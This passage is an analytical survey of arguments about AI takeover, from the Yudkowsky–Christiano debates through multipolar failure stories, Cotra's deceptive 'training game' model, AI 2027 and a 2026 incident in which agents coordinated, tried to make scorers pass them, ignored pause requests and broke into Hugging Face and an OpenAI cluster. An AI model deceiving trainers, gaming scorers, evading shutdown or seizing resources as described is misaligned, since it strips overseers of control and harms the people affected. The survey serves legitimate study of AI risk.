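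Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about the economy. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI killed everyone, so he thought the four-year doubling of world output would never happen. He expected regulation to block most of the benefits of weaker AI. Designing a vaccine already took about a day, he said, but getting permission to sell it took years. Christiano answered that AI could improve factories, robots, solar panels and computer chips, and that countries probably wouldn't all refuse these improvements.

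Yudkowsky pointed out that Christiano's picture also required everyone to know where to invest. Yudkowsky thought somebody might spend a billion dollars on the crucial approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million, as the Wright brothers had succeeded outside the main business of transport. Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as the most extreme case that was plausible for AI, and noted that even they had taken years and tens of billions of dollars. He agreed that he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

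Christiano expected companies to invest heavily in AI long before it became overwhelmingly powerful, eventually spending trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky said his own model practically ruled this out. Large technology companies have since come to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, which supports Christiano's prediction. But Christiano also predicted that competitors would erode Nvidia's high markup on AI chips. Its margins rose instead, and in 2024 it was for a time the world's most valuable company. Nvidia's lead was in selling chips, not in AI itself, but it lasted through the kind of heavy investment that Christiano expected to close such gaps.

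### The olympiad forecast

Two months later they found a question on which their forecasts differed and which events would settle within a few years. They asked whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. The AI had to be built before the contest and keep to its time limits.

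Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) at 16% or more, double the 8% forecast on Metaculus at the time. Christiano started at 4%, then moved to 8% after looking through ten past contests and finding some easier than he had remembered. He stayed at 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem. In Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he wrote that losing the bet would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He warned that few people had been working on automated proofs, so the result would be weak evidence about progress in crowded fields.

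In July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 out of 42 points on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of gold, though some solutions took up to three days. A year later Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced that DeepMind had reached the gold standard by solving five of the six problems for 35 points. The president of the olympiad confirmed the result, according to *Google DeepMind's Gemini achieves gold medal at Math Olympiad* (2025). A commenter on Christiano's post reported that he had accepted it.

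Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had thought an AI was likely to win gold. Because Yudkowsky gave it twice the probability Christiano did, a reader who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky about twice as much on similar questions. If no AI had won, the reader's trust would have shifted toward Christiano by only about 10%. Christiano said Yudkowsky had gained one bit of credit, but thought it reasonable to update less because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

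Christiano gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and it did not. DeepMind's 2024 systems solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but under his rule the hardest problem that year was problem 3, which the systems failed to solve. In 2025 the hardest was problem 6, which DeepMind's new system failed to solve.

DeepMind's result is poor evidence for a sudden jump. AI had scored one point below gold a year earlier, though it had needed days of computation then and now finished within the contest's time limit. The result also did not leave one company ahead. Simon Willison noted that OpenAI had published its own result two days earlier, with the same score on the same five problems.

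## Catastrophe without a single winner, 2018 to 2021

Bostrom's argument depended on one AI, or its owner, ending up stronger than everyone else. Gradual progress shared among many developers makes that less likely, so between 2018 and 2021 several researchers asked whether AI could ruin humanity's future even if no single AI or owner became that strong. They argued that an AI can do enormous damage without being able to rule the world, and that many AIs might take control together even if none could do so alone. Daniel Kokotajlo defended the older view, arguing that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff.

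### Enough power for a catastrophe

An AI could attack humanity, kill most people and then break down along with the power stations it runs on. By Bostrom's definition, it would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, because it couldn't have ruled the world. To cover such cases, Sotala (2018) proposed a weaker condition in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. An actor has a *major strategic advantage* if its technology and other strengths are great enough to threaten human society with a catastrophe. He counted a risk as catastrophic if it might do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more, about 0.13% of the world's population at the time.

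Only one actor or alliance can have a decisive advantage at a time, but any number can have a major one. Sotala noted that a person of ordinary intelligence who controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war, so several governments already meet his condition for a major advantage. This makes his claim about AI much easier to defend than Bostrom's. It also means that an AI with a major advantage needn't be ahead of anybody and may gain nothing by using it.

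Such an AI might need only one "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people, rather than superintelligence in every area. How good it had to be at this would depend on the world's defences.

Sotala also thought rivalry could make an AI attack before it was ready. Suppose an AI would have a 5% chance of taking over now and a 90% chance if it prepared for another year, but a rival is 97% likely to act first and shut it out. Waiting would give it only a 2.7% chance, so it has a better chance if it attacks now, though it would probably still fail, perhaps after killing millions. Rivals would make it harder for any AI to dominate the world, but they would also give each one a reason to strike early. The example assumes the AI has little to lose. An AI that expected to get much of what it wanted by cooperating would have a reason to wait, or never to attack.

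In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments hand so many functions to AIs that they can no longer do without them. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) treated this kind of gradual handover as a route to a decisive advantage over humans. By 2018, Sotala listed it as a case in which several AIs have only a major advantage.

### Losing control a little at a time

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described such a handover in more detail, as a story in two parts. Christiano thought that things would probably not go wrong through a powerful, malicious AI quickly winning a decisive advantage.

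The first part is about goals that are easy to measure. If someone wants Bob to vote for Alice, a machine can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is far less useful for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice. Christiano expected AI to widen this gap between easy and hard-to-measure goals throughout society. Police forces would get better at reducing complaints and reported crime, if necessary by hiding their failures. Companies would make profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People would correct the measures for a while, but eventually the corrections would need automated systems with measurable goals. A country that slowed this process would fall behind economically and militarily. People would get richer for some time, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. Later writers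 called a similar process gradual disempowerment.

In the second part, some AIs want power, which the first part doesn't require. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training, and a system that wanted influence would perform well in order to gain it. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he expected them to be hard to remove, since any test for good behaviour would reward them for appearing to behave well.

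As long as people could recover from a widespread failure, these systems would mostly try to be useful and look harmless. Occasionally one might still go badly wrong; an automated company, for example, might run off with the money. Eventually a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might give other systems a chance to defect. A few would stop doing their jobs, which would worsen the crisis and cause more systems to fail or defect, until people couldn't recover. Christiano called this a "correlated automation failure". It could also happen without violence, if generals gave an order and their automated forces ignored it. He said that people who were good at stopping small failures might never see a medium-sized one, and so might have no clear warning.

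The second part doesn't need one AI to be stronger than the rest. Unlike Bostrom's scenario, though, it needs each system to expect that enough others will defect too, because a system that defects alone will probably lose. The systems might defect together without planning it, just as depositors in a bank run all withdraw their money because they expect the others to. But some systems might do better by helping people restore order, and Christiano's story gives no strong reason why they wouldn't.

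Christiano said in a December 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that handing work to AIs might eventually be like having 100 billion employees. By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs together would be powerful enough to stop them from going back. He had also conceded in 2019 that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the older picture, with the same problems arising inside one laboratory.

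### The production web

In "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger called an AI system or technology *prepotent* if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and humanity couldn't stop it. Prepotence differs from a decisive strategic advantage, which belongs to someone, because a whole industry could be prepotent without anyone being in charge of it.

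Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, gave an example that he called the Production Web:

1. Competing technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them do.
2. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with each other. Together they can soon make everything they need, and they replace their human workers.
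3. They make deals too quickly for human banks, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose track of them. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that they harm consumers.
4. People eventually agree that the companies are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival, but by then the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs.
5. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

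None of these steps requires one company to dominate the others. The first depends on competition, and the web could contain thousands of companies of similar size. The fourth step does require the companies to be able to resist any attempt to shut them down, and in one version of the story governments couldn't do so without a civil war. Humanity therefore faces much the same imbalance of power as in Bostrom's scenario, although no single agent holds the advantage. Critch still has to explain how the machines get that power, and he says that people buy from them until it is too late to stop.

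Critch thought the order of events hardly mattered. In another version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers, and the result is the same. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if someone wanders off or different people lead. In the Production Web, competition keeps the process going, so fixing or shutting down one company wouldn't stop it.

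His faster version, the Flash Economy, takes little more than a year. Automated organisations build factories that build more factories, each taking about six hours to assemble. One of the three largest organisations starts to expand faster than the other two but doesn't try to defeat them. The three divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors to avoid a war, but humans die out anyway. In a story called Flash War, each of two countries sets up an automated system to detect an attack and retaliate with everything it has. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone.

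In the discussion that followed, Christiano asked why a company in the Production Web would stop benefiting its shareholders if its AI did what they wanted. He argued that such a company could compete as hard as any other and still spend the proceeds on its shareholders. When oxygen ran short, the company would work as hard to secure it as to secure electricity. He suspected that the story depended on badly aligned AIs after all.

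Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. A board might tell its automated chief executive to stop consulting it because the meetings slowed the company down. Every board might want the others to stop doing this, yet the boards might fail to reach an agreement. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, so a tiny flaw could matter a great deal over many decisions. That calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors, but owners who were running out of air would presumably try to. Much therefore depends on how large a disadvantage a company faces if it keeps serving people. Both men thought the disadvantage would be tiny in the long run, but Critch thought that companies that ignored human interests could win before then.

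### A lead worth decades

Kokotajlo accepted in 2019 that takeoff might be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would be able to win a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo began by comparing countries from different periods on an Elo scale, where a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of around 1910. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is ten times faster, and about four months when it is a hundred times faster.

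However, a country that is 30 years ahead has also had 30 years to build ships and train crews. The comparison with an AI project that is three years ahead therefore holds only if factories and armies speed up as much as research does.

Critics said that to get so far ahead, a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which every project can use all published discoveries plus the ones it has kept secret. Suppose the world has published 1,000 discoveries, the leader is hiding another 100, and each of 20 rivals is hiding ten. Together, the rivals have made twice as many secret discoveries as the leader, but each can use only 1,010 discoveries, while the leader can use 1,100.

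The rivals could overtake the leader by pooling their secrets, which would give them 1,200 if none overlapped. They could also refuse to trade with it. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be harder to run than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would just be another project that might win. But AI research also depends on chips that very few companies can make, so a coalition that included those companies could seriously harm the leader.

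A project that hides its discoveries also can't easily sell them. Kokotajlo replied that investors, parent companies or governments could pay for several years of research, as DeepMind's parent company was already doing. Britain had tried and failed to keep its industrial technology from spreading, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than one company does.

In Kokotajlo's example, the leading companies stop publishing, and the leader starts a year ahead. Leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months. He wrote that this would be equivalent to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. By his own multipliers, it would be equivalent to only 5 to 50 years, and would reach the 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times faster than it was then.

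In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, from January 2021, he wrote, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, which shrinks as everyone's research speeds up. He now thought that if a leader got 90% of its new ideas from public research, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. He still believed that a short lead would be enough if a project could keep it, and he thought a company that did 30% of the important research at the start of takeoff could probably win.

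Christiano's position was closer to Kokotajlo's own than Kokotajlo had expected. Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that faster progress would shorten the time this took, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo had started to pay less attention to decisive advantages than to "points of no return", after which people can do little to prevent a catastrophe, even if no one can yet rule the world. He now thought the most plausible disaster was a version of the second part of Christiano's story, in which powerful AIs form a coalition and overthrow the existing order.

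### Disempowerment in total

Two long restatements of the case for worrying about AI also left open how many AIs would take over. One was Richard Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles" (2020), which compared advanced AIs to a second intelligent species. Ngo argued that people might build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs might pursue large-scale goals of their own, that those goals might conflict with humanity's, and that the AIs would then gain control of the future. He treated both Christiano's scenarios and a takeover by a single AI as ways this could happen. Humans dominate gorillas as a group, without any one human being in control, and the comparison suggests that AIs could dominate humans in the same way. But competing AIs might well side with different groups of people, whereas humans have rarely needed gorillas as allies against other humans.

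*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divided the case for such a risk into six claims about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers will be able to build highly capable AIs that make plans and understand the world strategically | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
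| Aligned versions will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems will seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Together these give a probability of about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% the following year. The fifth claim is the closest to Bostrom's, but it is about the total power that misaligned systems gain, whether there is one system or thousands, and whether or not they cooperate. Even with this broader condition, Carlsmith thought humanity would probably keep control after AIs had done a trillion dollars of damage.

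### What researchers expected

By 2021 there were enough scenarios for Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin to classify them in "Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios". They defined a takeover as AIs with undesirable goals making the most consequential decisions about the future, which doesn't require a single AI to dominate. The table uses two of their variables, the speed of progress and the number of AIs that take over.

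| | One AI | Many AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden jump** | Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's self-improving AI | Critch's Flash Economy |
| **Gradual progress** | Kokotajlo's soft takeoff | Both parts of Christiano's story; Critch's Production Web |

Their third variable was what the AIs want and why. In the first part of Christiano's story, developers train AIs to pursue the wrong goal. In the second, the AIs learn to seek influence, though nobody chose that goal.

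A survey carried out in August 2020 asked which scenarios researchers found most likely. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, sent it to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied, a response rate of 56%. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and give the probability of each possible cause. The five named causes were Bostrom's single superintelligence, each part of Christiano's story, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median answer for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. (Medians don't have to add up to 100%.)

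Earlier surveys had mostly asked how likely a catastrophe was. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* warned that those surveys might have missed sceptics who didn't reply because they thought the subject was too silly. Most people in the 2020 sample already worked on the problem, so their answers are better evidence of which dangers specialists had in mind than of how dangerous AI is. Clarke and colleagues also cautioned that their scenarios overlapped and that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt".

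Within those limits, the typical respondent thought that if AI caused a catastrophe, there was at most about a one in eight chance that it would happen in Bostrom's way. The chance they gave to a decisive strategic advantage of any kind could have been higher, because a dictator who used AI to conquer the world would also have had one, but that case would have been counted under misuse or war.

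## Takeover by many copies of trained models, 2022 to 2026

A modern AI model costs far more to train than to run, so whoever has trained one can run many copies at once. Starting in 2022, several writers used this fact to rework the argument that AI could take over. In the simplest version, AI could take over if enough copies acted together, even if they were no smarter than people and no more advanced than other AIs.

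### Three hundred million copies

The best-known numbers come from Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he assumed for the sake of argument that AIs wanted to overthrow humanity and would cooperate to do it, and considered only whether they would win. He discussed their motives separately in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on his blog Cold Takes. His argument required only that the AIs could do any intellectual work that a person can do remotely from a computer.

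He took his estimates of cost from a report by Ajeya Cotra, his colleague. Training such an AI would take about 10^30 arithmetical operations, and running one copy would take about 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

The computing power used to train the model could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than 100 times as many copies as there are people in the American armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. If training had taken three months, the same machines could run more than 1.2 billion copies at once.

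The number of copies depends on the ratio of the computation used in training to the computation needed to run one copy, and this ratio can be much smaller for a real model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. It needs roughly 8 × 10^11 operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word), so a copy that writes ten tokens a second uses about 8 × 10^12 operations a second. The computation used to train it could therefore run about 150,000 copies for a year. Karnofsky's figure is some 2,000 times higher because he assumed a training run that used far more computation, without a matching rise in the computation needed to run each copy.

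Readers also pointed out that a company might have spent its whole budget on training. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay as much again once it worked. Another reader noted that an AI that had to keep learning might repeatedly incur a large share of its training cost, leaving less for copies. Karnofsky still expected the number of copies to grow, because the first ones could earn money to rent hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine.

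Carl Shulman had described a similar scenario in 2008, in which copies of human brains worked for a government or company. Karnofsky's copies work against everyone, so they have to survive attempts to switch them off. He thought they would need a "headquarters" where they could run safely. They might get people to rent servers and buy property for them, by promising them a share of power or blackmailing them. They might also fake a company's records to appear to be working for it while using its servers for themselves. Karnofsky expected businesses and armies to make a takeover much easier by putting AI in charge of robots, vehicles and drones.

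A population of 300 million AIs would still have to wait for experiments and factories, and copies of one model may share the same blind spots. But the most important assumption is that the AIs would take the same side. Karnofsky dismissed the idea that rival companies' AIs would keep each other in check because, he argued, only the total strength of AIs against humans matters. This is true only if the AIs side with each other. When a reader asked why they would, he said there was no clear answer, but thought it reasonably likely if developers had made them all in similar ways.

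### From good behaviour to a coup

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) is mainly about the question of motive, which Karnofsky had set aside. Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks and rewards it when people rate its work highly. Because people make mistakes, Alex sometimes gets more reward for telling them what they want to hear than for being honest. Alex understands how its training works, and learns to look safe and helpful while breaking the rules whenever that increases its reward. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

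While Alex is in the laboratory, this does little harm. Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research, including research that makes the copies more numerous and capable. Decades of innovation happen within months. Cotra compared Magma's staff to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of the next three centuries. The staff can see whether profits are rising, but not why. By then, Alex can get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by pleasing the people who give them. If Alex tries this too early and fails, Magma punishes it, which may only teach it to be more patient.

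Cotra argued that a takeover was more likely than not if three conditions held: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this way of training keeps working as models grow, and nobody takes more than the obvious precautions. She didn't think the first and third were necessarily true, and she expected events to unfold more gradually than in her story.

Training can reward deception, but it is harder to say what a model learns from that. Alex might learn to flatter its raters without forming any general plan to maximise reward. Cotra answered that most other long-term motives would also give Alex a reason to seize control. Her argument still requires Alex to have strong long-term motives of some kind, which she thought likely in a model that companies had trained to carry out ambitious plans.

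### One decisive act

Yudkowsky held the older view that an AI would win by being vastly more intelligent. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster, repeats his earlier story in which an AI orders proteins by e-mail. He thought people could learn a lot from weaker systems, but would have to succeed on the "first critical try" with a system strong enough to kill everyone.

He thought the leading project would have little time. He guessed that two years after one developer could build a system capable of destroying the world, five others could do the same. A careful developer would therefore have to build a safe AI and then use it for a *pivotal act*, something large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips that AI runs on. He said he didn't recommend this and was using it to show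 roughly how much power the act would need.

A developer that could do this against the will of every government would have a decisive strategic advantage, or something very close to one. Yudkowsky was therefore asking the careful project to win such an advantage and use it once, within a few months or years. Its rivals would probably treat the attempt as an attack, and if they saw it coming they would have strong reason to attack first. Christiano replied later that month that no single act had to be pivotal. Aligned AIs could reduce the danger by helping with safety research, demonstrating the risks to governments and taking up the opportunities that a hostile AI would need to grow. His alternative requires much less of any one project, but it works only if careless projects don't become overwhelmingly powerful in the meantime.

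Yudkowsky also denied that competition between AIs would protect people. He expected 20 superintelligences with different goals to make a deal that left humanity out, because they could check each other's promises by examining each other's code. If so, Karnofsky's copies wouldn't need similar goals to cooperate. But people can't read most of what is inside a trained network, and nobody has shown that a superintelligence could read another well enough to trust it.

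### The race ending and Sable

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with two endings. They offered it as a prediction, not a recommendation. In the "race" ending, an American company called OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, so together they do 15 million years of thinking in a year. OpenBrain's staff find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, but China is close behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals.

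Agent-5 gains power mainly by being useful. Officials come to depend on its advice, and an arms race with China gives them a reason to let it build robot factories. The Chinese AI is also misaligned, and the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty that humans welcome. Under the treaty, both countries hand control to a jointly designed AI that pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals. In 2030, when robots can run the economy without people, the new AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In 1962, Good had imagined American and Russian machines merging, but he had hoped this would bring peace.

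The scenario depends on people continuing to trust an AI after they have caught its predecessor cheating. The close vote and the Chinese threat make that believable for one company in one crisis, but less believable over years and across many agencies that each have their own reasons to be suspicious.

The first version also had one company far ahead in the United States. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. Having more companies doesn't necessarily mean that power is spread among many independent actors. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of one to three models, about ten minds would decide almost everything.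 He was counting all copies of a model as one mind, which is reasonable if they keep the same values, but a company can also give copies different instructions and use some to watch the rest.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book's central story follows an AI called Sable, which uses an overnight run on a huge number of chips to plan its escape. It gets copies of itself out of the company, makes money and recruits people. Later it spreads an engineered disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for treatment and labour. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't claim to know how an AI would really win. They compared predicting the outcome to watching someone play a much stronger chess program, where a spectator can predict the winner without predicting the moves.

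Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, suggests that AI researchers may underestimate the danger because it is hard to imagine how such a machine would subdue humanity. That may be true, but without a clear account of how it would happen, the claim is hard to test. The chess comparison also assumes that the better thinker reliably wins. Chess players start with equal pieces and see the whole board, whereas Sable starts with almost nothing and must guess how people, laboratories and diseases will behave.

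| Account | Who gains the advantage | Where the lead comes from | How fast it grows | How it becomes power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | AIs collectively | Cheap copying | Quickly, as copies pay for more copies | A safe base, human allies, then weapons |
| Cotra | Copies of one model | Copies doing research, partly on themselves | Decades of progress in months | Control of work that people can't follow |
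| *AGI Ruin* | One AI, or several acting as one | Far greater intelligence | Possibly too fast for people to react | Molecular machines |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | An American and a Chinese AI | Automated research | About three years | Trusted advice, robots, biological weapons |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | One AI | Far more thinking than people can supervise | One night to plan, much longer to win | Stolen computing, human helpers, disease |

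In most of these accounts, an AI's lead over humans matters much more than its lead over other AIs. A rival that steals a model from a company or state reduces that developer's lead, but if the copies share the AI's goals, the theft also helps the AI by increasing their number.

### Losing power without a battle

Jan Kulveit, a researcher in Prague, and five co-authors argued in "Gradual Disempowerment" (January 2025) that people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AIs fill those roles more cheaply, institutions lose a reason to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues pointed to states that live on oil revenue, which can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Losses of influence could also reinforce each other. Companies with automated workforces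 could lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that no longer relied on its citizens would have less reason to refuse.

This is close to the first part of Christiano's 2019 story, but Kulveit and colleagues explained more fully why laws and elections might not stop the process. Nobody in their account has a decisive strategic advantage, and there may be no takeover to detect. Owning the machines and voting to tax them would protect people for as long as governments enforced those rights against the interests of whatever produced the governments' income. Oil states show that governments can become less responsive to their citizens, but Norway became rich on oil and stayed democratic, so strong institutions may be able to prevent this.

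Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected the idea of a rapid takeover in "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025). They distinguished between new AI methods, useful products, and the slow changes in how people and organisations work. Electric motors took about 40 years to transform factories, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's economic effects to take decades too, even if its abilities improved quickly.

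They also distinguished an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. An AI could be very capable but have little power if people limited its permissions, monitored it and kept ways of stopping it. They thought an AI would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones, so dangerous behaviour would usually show up early.

Cotra's story contains a reply to that last point. Alex passes every minor test because it understands that it is being tested. Slow adoption is a stronger objection to some accounts than to others. Agent-5 needs governments and factories to adopt it within a few years, and Karnofsky expected AIs to gain most of their strength from ordinary business use. Sable takes what it needs without waiting for customers, but an AI that steals would still need people or robots to make weapons if it wanted an army. Later in 2025,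 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with members of the *AI 2027* team. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until a much stronger form of general AI arrived, and that such an AI wouldn't be normal if people built and deployed it soon.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models by running tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

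Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They divided up the work, and one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. According to Wijk and colleagues, this cooperation let the agents reach milestones that none could have reached alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI.

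This is evidence on the question Karnofsky's readers had asked. One internal model was behind most of the attack, and Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, attributed roughly 5% of it to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of a model, with some help from a related model, can evidently find each other and organise without being told to. But cooperation was easy here because many agents faced the same obstacle and gained from the same trick. The attack doesn't show what copies would do if their tasks conflicted.

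The agents were also poorly coordinated compared with those in takeover stories. OpenAI reported that they got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Most already had the answers they needed, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. The attack didn't improve their scores. According to Greenblatt, the agents rarely tried to deceive people, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

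This falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage. The agents had no weapons or factories, and they ran on computers that OpenAI owned. Many stopped on 12 July because their test runs ended. A week later, a security alert led OpenAI to the rest, and the company began shutting the tests down. An AI with a decisive advantage would have to keep operating after the people it threatened had noticed, and OpenAI did not have to overcome that kind of resistance.

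The incident is less reassuring about the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Agents had left messages for each other during training in May. A team at OpenAI saw some of this, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. The alert came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The outside investigators may also have missed things, because OpenAI set the dates they could examine and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

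The control that agents gained over OpenAI's own cluster is the part most relevant to Karnofsky's argument. A group of agents that used such access to keep running in secret would have the beginnings of the headquarters he describes, on hardware that someone else was paying for. It would still need money, allies and weapons, as well as a goal more lasting than passing a test.

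## Automated AI research and the growth of a small lead, 2023 to 2026

A company that can run many copies of a capable model can use them to develop the next one. Good and Yudkowsky had reasoned about this feedback loop mostly from first principles and analogies. From 2023 on, researchers tried to measure it using data on how fast AI improves and how much research each improvement takes.

### From a fifth of all tasks to all of them

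Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defined takeoff as starting when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ending when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means organisations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year if they prioritised it.

His model measures progress in *effective compute*, the product of how efficiently the software uses computation, how much computation a dollar buys, and how many dollars go into the largest training run. Davidson guessed that an AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as one able to do a fifth of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He based these estimates on indirect evidence, such as the difference between GPT-2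 and GPT-3, or how ability varies with brain size in people and animals.

He then estimated how fast developers would cross that gap. A rough calculation that assumed rising investment but no help from AI gave eight years. A fuller model, in which AI gradually takes over research and other work, gave five. Davidson also ran the model many times with different assumptions. The median result was about three years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. He expected the next step, from AI that matches human professionals to AI far beyond them, to take less than a year.

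The model treats the world's AI research as a single effort, so it has no leader or follower. In its central figures, effective compute grows 10,000-fold in three years. If that growth is steady, a project six months ahead has only about 4.6 times as much effective compute as its rival, which is a useful advantage but far from dominance. A small lead could matter much more in the year after those three, when AI does all the research.

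Davidson himself listed several weaknesses in the model. It leaves out data as an input and delays in putting AI to use. It also assumes that 2020 methods could have produced human-level AI with enough computing power, so it can't represent the kind of win Yudkowsky expected, in which a project discovers a new approach.

### When each doubling comes sooner

New chips take years to design and manufacture and depend on suppliers in many countries, while software needs no factories or suppliers. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) therefore separated the software feedback loop from the loops that run through chip design and production. The software loop matters most for a decisive advantage, because one company could run it on computers it already has.

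Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether that loop could keep speeding up without new hardware. The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful AI research.

Let *S* be the level of software and *E* the cumulative research effort, with both starting at 1. Then

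*S* = *E*^*r*.

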